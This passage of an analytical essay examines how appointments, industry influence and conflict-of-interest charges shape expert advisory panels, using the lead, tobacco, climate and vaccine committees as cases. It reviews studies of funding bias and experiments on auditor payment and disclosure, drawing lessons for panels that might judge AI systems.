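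The official level stayed at 10 micrograms for another decade. In January 2012 the committee recommended abandoning it because no level of lead is known to be safe for children. That May the CDC replaced it with a reference value of 5, which identified the 2.5% of children with the most lead in their blood. Nobody can say whether the rejected nominees would have acted sooner, and the evidence that they would have comes from people close to the committee, including Weitzman. Still, the timing of the replacements and Banner's appointment make it hard to believe that the secretary's office was indifferent to the result. The office also didn't need to capture anyone. Banner may have sincerely believed what he said in court, and appointing him was legal.

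### Supplying the evidence

The Institute of Medicine, another part of the National Academies, kept industry scientists off its tobacco panel. In 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked it how to judge tobacco products that might be less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. The institute assembled a committee of 12 experts from inside and outside tobacco control. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) reconstructs what the companies did next from about 1,000 internal tobacco documents and 80 files released by the National Academies.

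In November 1999 a law firm acting for Philip Morris called the study's director, Kathleen Stratton. The lawyers learned that the committee would probably invite companies to submit information, and that the conflict-of-interest rules did not cover the outside experts who would review the draft report. One of the reviewers the institute used was a lawyer from another firm that represented the tobacco industry. Philip Morris's lawyers attended the committee's first public meeting and noted how members reacted to each answer. They also compiled a report on every member, listing publications and sponsors. A lobbying firm suggested that Philip Morris could get a renowned scientific organisation to set up a parallel panel, which would work with the company's scientists and later introduce them to the committee.

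One of the company's managers also proposed three extra or alternative panel members, all with links to the industry. One was William Rickert, who had chaired two Canadian committees on the same subject and whose laboratory signed a $950,000 contract with Philip Morris within the next year. The Canadian committees had included industry scientists, and their reports printed those members' minority opinions directly beneath the majority's conclusions. In his preface, Rickert described "major disagreement" over whether nicotine was addictive. The American institute avoided this by banning industry members.

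Philip Morris also wrote to the institute that the committee did not clearly include anyone with deep knowledge of cigarettes, and offered its own scientists' help. The offer was self-interested but also reasonable. For years, low-tar cigarettes had done well in smoking-machine tests because holes in the filter diluted the smoke. Human smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or smoked harder, and got as much nicotine as before, which the industry called "smoker compensation". A committee might have missed such things if it refused to talk to the companies, but if it relied on them, it might have heard only what their lawyers approved. Experts judging an AI system would have the same difficulty, since its developer would hold much of the evidence.

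In January 2000 Stratton invited Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson to discuss what information they could provide, adding that the invitation was not an endorsement of their products or opinions. Industry employees and consultants produced most of the material the companies then gave the committee, and lawyers vetted it carefully.

*Clearing the Smoke*, the committee's 2001 report, recommended that companies should need a regulator's approval, based on scientific evidence, before claiming that a product reduced exposure or risk. It would have let them sell a new product without approval if they made no such claim, disclosed its composition and certified that it was unlikely to be more harmful than similar ones. Some tobacco-control advocates thought these rules protected the public too little. The companies were pleased and looked for ways to use the report in their business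 and lobbying.

Tan and colleagues warn that their evidence does not show cause and effect, and that the institute might have reached the same conclusions without the industry's involvement. The report supports this warning, because it contains recommendations that a tobacco company would hardly have asked for. The institute recommended that manufacturers bear the burden of proving health claims, and that the regulator be able to issue subpoenas and set limits on contaminants. The documents do show how little the ban on industry members covered. The companies could still supply evidence, brief the committee and study its members, and someone from a law firm that worked for them could comment on the draft.

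### Removing a critic

Deborah Rice, a toxicologist for the state of Maine, lost her place on an EPA panel after the industry complained about her. In 2006 the EPA had recruited outside experts to review the risks of deca, a flame retardant that researchers were finding in young children's bodies, and made Rice the chair. She had worked at the EPA and won one of its scientific awards in 2004 for research on lead. The panel submitted its report in February 2007.

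In May the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, wrote to the EPA that Rice might not be impartial enough for a fair review. It noted, among other evidence, that she had told Maine's legislature that deca was dangerous and had urged the state to phase it out. The EPA dismissed her. In August it issued a revised report with the other four reviewers' comments and a note that it had excluded one reviewer's comments because of "the perception of a potential conflict of interest". Needleman, who discloses that he was a friend of Rice, says that the agency never examined the charge and removed her name from the text.

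The complaint had some substance. A scientist who has asked legislators to ban a chemical has taken a public position on much the same question the panel must answer, and a manufacturer could fairly wonder what would change her mind. But a position is different from a financial tie, and Representative John Dingell, who was investigating the EPA's panels, pointed out in March 2008 that the trade association had not accused Rice of having any money at stake. He thought it made no sense to disqualify reviewers for their expertise on a chemical, and he noted that the EPA routinely used chemical industry employees as reviewers.

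The EPA could have printed Rice's testimony next to her comments and let readers decide how much to discount them. Instead it deleted the comments, along with any arguments they contained. An argument about toxicity can be checked regardless of who makes it, as Fisher's objection about smoking was. The removal did not keep deca on the market for long, because manufacturers agreed in 2009 to phase it out in the United States.

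Needleman's remedy is no better than the EPA's. He recalls another EPA panel, on testing pesticides on people, where most members had some connection to industry. He says he could identify most of the sponsored members by how tendentious their arguments were. Nobody else can apply that test, and a trade association could also call Rice's arguments tendentious.

### What "fairly balanced" requires

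The main American law on such panels, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, covers groups that federal agencies set up or use to get collective advice. An agency must give each committee a written charter and, with some exceptions, announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and in relation to the work the committee does. The agency must also guard against inappropriate influence from special interests and from whoever appoints the members. Since 1997 the National Academies have had separate rules with similar aims.

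The law does not define a fair balance. According to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling on the vaccine committee, agencies have considerable freedom because many different mixtures of members could be fair. Judges ask whether a committee's membership suits its purpose. If it does not, people directly affected by the committee's work can sue.

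A "balanced" panel can mislead even when an agency takes balance seriously. Suppose 90 of the 100 people qualified to judge an AI system think it is unsafe for a certain use. A panel with five members from each side looks balanced, but observers who see it split would conclude that the profession is evenly divided. A panel that matched the profession would have nine members who think the system unsafe and one who does not, and the minority could fairly complain of being outnumbered. The Act lets the agency choose between these two kinds of panel.

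In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer for the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, which was to write a report on greenhouse gases and the American climate. All five were already known for criticising mainstream climate assessments, and they worked without public meetings. In their report, published that July, they argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies to prevent it could do more harm than good. On the same day, the EPA cited the group's work in a proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

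Wright said that he had not controlled the group's conclusions, but he had little need to, because he had picked people whose opinions were public. Suppose that one in ten climate researchers shared their general outlook (an invented figure). Five researchers picked at random would then all share it about once in 100,000 draws. Whether or not the five were right, their agreement gave the public almost no information about what climate researchers in general think.

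The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, and Wright dissolved the group the next month. On 30 January 2026, six months after the report came out, Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the Act. In February the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, relying on arguments about its legal powers rather than on the group's science. Critics can cite the ruling whenever someone uses the report, but the law did not stop the department from forming the panel or the panel from publishing.

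### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. Federal law relies on its recommendations to determine which vaccines insurers must cover without charge and which ones the government buys for poor children. The official schedule also affects doctors' protection from lawsuits.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He announced the first replacements two days later and added more in September and January. The new committee voted in June against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it stopped recommending routine Covid vaccination and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to give hepatitis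 B vaccine to infants whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. The split suggests that Kennedy had not secured every vote, though he needed only a majority.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy held that they were likely to prove that the new committee broke the Act. Of the 15 members then serving, he found at most six with meaningful experience of vaccines, including two recent appointees whom he assumed to be qualified without checking. Six others appeared to have no relevant expertise, among them a psychiatrist, a specialist in emergency medicine and a paediatric cardiologist. The remaining three had some experience, but too little. One of these three, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both in the months around his appointment.

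Murphy accepted that many of these people were accomplished in their own fields, but he argued that a committee made up largely of people who are not vaccine experts cannot represent the range of opinion among vaccine experts. This is a useful way to apply the balance rule because the judge did not have to decide whose opinions about vaccines were correct. However, an official could satisfy this test by appointing only vaccine experts who share an unusual view, much as Wright did with climate researchers.

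He also gave weight to how the members had been chosen. The usual process took about two years. It began with a wide call for candidates, who submitted letters of recommendation and forms on ethics and conflicts of interest. A steering committee then reviewed the candidates. On the most generous reading, Kennedy's process took less than four months and included limited outreach. The government published no notice asking for nominations.

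The government defended the appointments in *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), arguing that the committee was fairly balanced and that the CDC could change its recommendations without consulting the committee. It told Murphy that every member had an advanced degree and that together they covered a wide range of clinical and research work. But it offered little evidence beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy noted that better evidence might yet show that some members were qualified. His ruling was preliminary, so he was deciding who would probably win the case.

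The order blocked 13 appointees and suspended the committee's votes. It also suspended the CDC's January 2026 decision to cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. The CDC had made those cuts on the advice of three other health officials, without involving the committee. Officials may bypass a panel when they cannot get the answer they want from it or do not want to wait for one. Murphy held that Congress had required the committee's involvement. In August, President Trump responded to the setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, as Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported.

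The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, described both sides' arguments. The government's lawyer said the order had crippled the committee, which had too few members to meet, and that Kennedy could not sensibly appoint more while a judge might block them too. The medical groups' lawyer said keeping the 13 off the committee was an important protection for public health. Some of the judges were uneasy about the order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, or what harm this was meant to prevent.

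Barron's doubt is serious. Murphy had faulted the qualifications of nine of the 13 members but blocked all 13. There may be a good reason for that, since balance is a property of the whole committee and a judge cannot restore it by removing only the weakest members. But if courts can suspend a panel whenever its balance is in dispute, any interested party with good lawyers has a way to stop a panel it dislikes. The medical groups are also an interested party, since Murphy found that their member doctors spent unpaid time because of the new schedule, though they can have that interest and still be concerned for children's health.

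The committee has not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings by October and expected to cancel a third. While it cannot meet, the older recommendations have largely come back into force, which suits the medical groups. But nobody can add a new vaccine to them in the usual way, so a safe and effective vaccine could go unrecommended for as long as the dispute lasts, even if no expert has voted against it.

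The Act therefore had more effect here than in the climate case. But the ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and by then the CDC had put the committee's three disputed votes into effect. The balance rule gave the court a reason to reject the replacements, but it did much less for the 17 experts whom Kennedy had dismissed, and the order did not reinstate them.

The Act's balance rule may not apply to a panel whose decisions take effect without an official's approval. *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) records that Murphy asked whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had taken the vaccine committee outside the Act. The medical groups said it had not, because the committee's recommendations trigger insurance coverage only once the CDC's director adopts them. If that is the right test, a federal panel that could clear or block an AI system by its own vote might fall outside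 the Act, and Congress would have to write a separate balance rule for it.

### Conflict-of-interest charges as protection and as pretext

When Kennedy dismissed the 17 members, he accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said he was restoring public trust in vaccines. He also removed outside medical societies' representatives from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, and called those societies special interest groups. The plaintiffs said all of this was a pretext for installing people who agreed with him. Murphy did not rule on that claim. He had found the committee unbalanced, so he saw no need to decide whether anyone had exerted undue influence.

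An official can use a true charge of conflict of interest as a pretext for clearing out a panel. Many people who know a product well have worked with the companies that make it, so the official will often find real ties to cite. The official's motives are hard to prove, but outsiders can see whether the charge names a particular person and tie, whether the penalty fits the charge, and whether the replacements have to meet the same standard.

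Kennedy does badly on all three. He dismissed the whole committee at once, although conflicts of interest are individual and members can usually deal with them by disclosing them or sitting out a vote. He then filled the seats without the earlier screening process, which had included conflict-of-interest forms. The complaint against Rice was more specific, since it named her and cited her testimony, but it fails on consistency because the EPA kept using reviewers employed by the chemical industry.

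By contrast, a man whom the lead industry was paying as an expert witness passed the conflict check for the 2002 lead committee. Five years later, another agency of the same administration removed Rice, who had no known financial stake, over a perceived conflict of interest. The agencies' procedures may explain some of the difference. But anyone who saw only the two results could conclude that publicly criticizing a product was a stronger reason to disqualify an expert than being paid by its makers.

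The Institute of Medicine's ban on industry scientists was a better use of the same idea. It applied to every company, was in place before the committee began work, and still let companies submit evidence under their own names. Its weakness was that it did not cover the peer reviewers. The EPA was also restrained in 1972. It doubted that the National Research Council's panel was independent, but it punished nobody and left the report public, so the lead industry was free to quote it.

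Kennedy both accused and judged the vaccine committee, and the EPA decided Rice's case without investigating the charge, according to Needleman. An AI panel could have an office that does not appoint its members investigate and decide complaints against them, and let the accused member reply before losing a seat. A developer or campaign group could still bring a well-founded complaint, but would have to prove it to that office.

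## Statistical studies of funding and expert conclusions

To estimate how much an ordinary financial tie shifts an expert's conclusions, researchers collect many articles, trials or votes, sort them by who paid the people involved, and compare the results. Company records and panel histories cannot provide this estimate because they mostly concern people who were already under suspicion. Most of these statistical studies are about medicine, where journals and regulators ask experts to declare their funding.

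### Reviews of passive smoking

Reviews of passive smoking show one of the widest gaps between the conclusions of industry-affiliated authors and those of other authors. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

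BMJ's news report on the study, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, described this as "88 times more likely", a common misreading of an odds ratio. A *risk ratio* compares the two percentages, and 94% is about seven times 13%. An *odds ratio* compares odds, meaning the number of cases that went one way divided by the number that went the other. The odds were 29 to 2 (14.5) for industry-affiliated authors and 10 to 65 (about 0.15) for the rest, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 94. Barnes and Bero's figure of 88 is this ratio after they adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review. With either ratio, 1 means no difference. The two ratios are close when an outcome is rare but can differ greatly when it is common, so an odds ratio in a headline often makes a gap sound bigger than it is.

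The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 16 to 477. It is so wide because only two of the industry's authors disagreed with its position, but even the lower end is a very large difference. Adjusting for article quality barely changed the estimate, so poor scholarship doesn't explain the difference. The main weakness is that the comparison cannot show whether tobacco money changed anyone's mind or went to scientists who already doubted the danger. In either case, readers at the time could not easily have taken the funding into account, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose its source.

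### Sponsored trials

Tobacco may be an extreme case. The most cited estimate for ordinary medical research is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

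Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The evidence is poor on harms, which a safety panel would care about more. Only four papers measured whether sponsored studies reported harms more favourably, and the risk ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias or with none.

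The main weakness of these pooled figures is that they mix different products, tested on different patients against different alternatives. The newer *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials, all with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds ratio is 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4), but the risk ratio is only about 1.15. The comparison includes no independent trials, so it probably understates whatever difference sponsorship makes.

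A 2026 review, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, found the same pattern in food research. It reports that studies with meat-industry ties were 16 times more likely to favour meat products. The review used logistic regression, which produces odds ratios, so this figure probably needs the same correction as the tobacco one. The estimate is also less certain because only a small share of the studies had any industry involvement.

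### Votes on drug committees

The best evidence on how expert panel members behave comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees. On these committees, outside experts declare their financial ties and then vote in public on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the records of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug advisory committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Recusals occurred in about 1% of appearances. They could analyze voting at 76 of the meetings, each with a yes-or-no question about a particular drug.

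Members with a tie to either the drug's sponsor or a competitor were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without ties at the same meeting (1.03 to 1.17). Surprisingly, the clearest effect came from ties to competitors, where the ratio was 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28). Members with these ties cast 36 favourable votes, compared with about 30 expected from the voting rates of colleagues without ties. For ties to the sponsor, the ratio was 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39), which is too imprecise to show which way those members leaned. The main weakness is the small sample. Members can't be compared on a unanimous vote, and 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, which left 11 usable meetings for sponsor ties.

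Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight, but the overall result did not change at any meeting. Critics of the FDA had done the study, but the agency's supporters welcomed it as proof that its conflict rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie and colleagues mistakenly wrote that each person with a conflict made it 10% more likely that the meeting would favour the drug, when the 1.10 applies to one person's vote. When they compared whole meetings, they found no relation between the share of members with ties and the outcome.

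In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members tied only to the sponsor from members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors. Members in the first group stand to gain only if the sponsor does well, while those in the second may have income from competing companies, so losing one client would matter less to them.

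FDA advisory committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting its way compared with members who had no ties (p = 0.03, meaning that a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if the ties made no difference). For members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). For those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, it was 4.97 (p = 0.005). The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. Members in general had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those tied only to it and 84% for those on its advisory boards alone. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that fees for speaking and similar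 work from both the sponsor and its competitors were associated with lower odds of a favourable vote.

The distinction is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests. The p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for members tied only to the sponsor and 0.8 to 1.8 for those tied to both sides. These overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. The interval for advisory boards is about 1.6 to 15, so that effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

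The average association between financial ties and favourable votes is modest. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, combined 17,816 committee votes from three studies and found that members with financial ties were 1.14 times as likely to vote for a product (1.07 to 1.21). Comparing whole meetings with at least one such member to those with none gave a ratio of 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45). They judged that 15 of the 21 studies in their review had not adequately accounted for other differences between the cases compared, such as the drug or the patients.

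Nobody seems to have repeated the vote studies on recent data, and there are fewer votes to study. About half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. Newer research examines ties that the older studies largely missed. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines how often drug companies fund the advocacy groups to which the committees' public representatives belong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2026 that the FDA had not finalised guidance on how it judges members' conflicts of interest, more than 13 years after a law required it.

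### Selection or influence

The figures so far show an association between funding and experts' conclusions, but people disagree about the cause. Some argue that money biases experts' judgement. Others argue that companies fund promising products and like-minded experts, who would have reached the same conclusions unpaid.

Sponsored trials do well on the usual quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments and followed patients to the end. The Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other trials on these points, and sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment (risk ratio 1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50). Lundh and colleagues inferred an industry bias that the standard checks miss. A sceptic could instead infer that there is no bias, because companies know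 their products and spend money testing the good ones.

Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* described a 2010 analysis in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. But the industry-funded trials tended to come later in a drug's development, after earlier tests had weeded out many failures, so some of that 35-point gap would exist even if every researcher were impartial.

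Comparing trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives removes much of this problem. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, applied this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its own maker was involved, about half the average advantage drugs showed over the alternative (0.35). The estimate was still 0.14, and statistically significant, after allowing for how long the drug had been on the market. The estimate for antipsychotics alone, a much smaller group, was indistinguishable from zero.

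Oostrom also confirmed part of the sceptics' case, since companies did choose more effective drugs to test. They also chose weaker drugs to test them against, which is less innocent. Neither choice can explain the 0.17 gap, because the comparison holds both drugs fixed. Most of the gap arose because trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published. Adding unpublished trials shrank the gap, and it was also smaller among trials registered publicly before they started. The main weakness is that nobody assigned funders at random, so sponsored trials may have differed in ways the records don't capture.

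On this evidence, a sponsor can distort the literature even if every trial is honest. An AI developer that ran ten sound tests and published only the six reassuring ones would have the same effect, and an examiner who checked those six for errors would find none. The choice of which questions to study and which results to publish can't explain everything, however. The Cochrane review found that conclusions agreed with a study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This difference lies in how authors described results they had already reported.

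The explanations for experts' votes are much harder to separate. If members voted for their own financial interest, those with ties to a competitor should have opposed the sponsor's drug, but Lurie and colleagues found that they favoured it. The researchers suggested, among other explanations, that any industry tie may indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry, which would fit the idea that companies hire people for views they already hold. Pham-Kanter found that members who worked for both the sponsor and its rivals did not favour the sponsor, which seems to count against a general liking for industry. Companies could still be choosing people for their views, because a company would naturally invite doctors who believe in its drug onto its advisory board, and they would then vote for the drug whether or not the company had paid them.

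Expertise complicates the comparison further, since companies want to hire people who know the subject. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that FDA advisers with industry ties published more and won more federal research grants. They used a statistical model to estimate each adviser's skill and bias separately, and found that ties were associated with more of both. Removing the ties would only slightly change the chance of a favourable vote. The model improves on a simple count of votes but does not show whether the bias came before the money.

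Cooper and Golec (2019) found that FDA committee members with conflicts of interest were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. They also found that after Congress passed a law that in effect kept members with conflicts off the committees, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what one would expect if conflicts biased members toward industry. The drugs under review may have changed over the same years, so this evidence is only suggestive. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also links members' associations with advocacy groups to votes for approval in some cases and against it in others.

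Of these studies, Oostrom's does the most to separate the possible explanations for bias in sponsored research, but none establishes whether payment changes experts' conclusions or companies hire experts who already agree with them. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same experts before and after they took a company's money, or assign payment at random, as economists have done with auditors. The remedy depends on the answer. If payment causes the bias, a panel could require members to give up their ties well before they vote. If companies hire experts who already agree with them, this requirement would change nothing, and only choosing different members would help.

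### Close votes on a safety panel

Suppose that nine experts vote on whether to clear an AI system, that a majority decides, and that the evidence is close enough to give each independent member a 52% chance of voting yes. Now replace some of them with members whose only ties are to the developer, and let these vote yes as often as Pham-Kanter's two groups did. If all nine vote independently, the panel clears the system this often:

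| Members tied only to the developer | If each has a 63% chance of voting yes | If each has an 84% chance (advisory board members) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 58% | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 80% |

One member's vote decides the result only when the other eight split four to four, which happens about 27% of the time on this panel. If strong evidence against the system left each independent member with a 20% chance of voting yes, an even split would happen about 5% of the time. One member with an ordinary financial tie (an odds ratio of 1.49) would then raise the chance of clearance from 2.0% to 2.3%. Real members also see the same evidence and hear each other speak, so they agree more often than this calculation assumes. This helps explain why Lurie and colleagues found a bias in individual votes but no changed results.

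Members with financial ties to a company can decide a close vote. In 2005 an FDA committee considered the safety of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Of the votes cast by members who had taken consulting fees from the makers, 93% favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the other votes. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting but left it out of their analysis because it fell outside their study period and the FDA classed it as a general discussion. Experts are likely to split over frontier AI, so a safety panel may have more close votes than unanimous ones.

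The same arithmetic applies if a rival or a campaign wants to block a safe system, but there is much less evidence that ties to such opponents affect votes. A study in The Milbank Quarterly found no detectable bias among drug committee members with ties to competitors, and none of these studies separately examines experts paid to oppose a product.

Barring everyone with a financial tie, the simplest rule, can deprive a panel of expertise it needs. One FDA committee judged the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A ban would also let a developer disqualify a likely critic by first hiring that person as a consultant. A panel that has to include some experts with ties could publish the count with and without their votes, and treat the verdict as unsettled if excluding those votes changes the outcome.

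## Experiments on payment, disclosure and staged disagreement

Randomised experiments can separate selection from influence, which the studies of trials and votes could not. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned payment to scientists judging an AI system, but researchers have run related experiments on pollution auditors, students acting as advisers, newspaper readers and AI programs that do research.

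### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a different arrangement.

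Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. In the first year, every auditor received 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Other factories reported paying about 24,000, less than the roughly 40,000 that a full audit of a typical factory cost, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

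Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' repeat readings were over the limit. The auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, when only 19% were. Some factories were much cleaner than their audits suggested, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

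Factories under the new arrangement responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other factories. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution (0.05) was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. These factories had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence on air pollution.

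The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the new arrangement got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks together. With only 473 factories, the sample was too small to test each part alone. The parts also depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still invent the figures, and a factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories, so the bonus probably helped. But all the auditors in the scheme became eligible for it at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

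Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the medical studies, because the same firms reached different conclusions when their incentives changed. The new arrangement also made false reports much easier to catch, so payment alone may not explain the whole change.

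Gujarat adopted part of the reform statewide in 2015, requiring random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Advocates of a pooled fund for AI evaluators can cite the experiment as evidence for the whole package, but not for the fund alone. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might shrink over time if, for example, the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

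### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is easier than changing who pays. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's conflict will discount the advice. This works only if they discount it by about the right amount and the disclosure doesn't make the advice worse.

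Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that both conditions can fail. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment in full. It used 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to a listener, who saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Listeners earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the listener was accurate, and others when the listener guessed too high. Advisers also privately recorded their own best guesses, which showed how much they exaggerated.

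| What the adviser was rewarded for | Advice minus adviser's own best guess | Listener's average error | Listener's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated about twice as much when listeners knew about the conflict. Listeners who knew were somewhat more sceptical and set their guesses about $2.50 further below the advice. But the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses ended up further from the truth.

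Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, close to the jars' true average of $18.16, though individual guesses were further off. A follow-up with 261 people used local house prices, which participants could judge better, and kept each adviser with the same listener for four rounds. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those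 rewarded for high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the listener did not know of the conflict of interest, and $255,000 when the advisers had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

Another of Cain's tests suggests why listeners discount too little. He and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' estimates. Telling students that the suggestions' author had wanted them to answer too high, or too low, made no significant difference.

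### When disclosure helps

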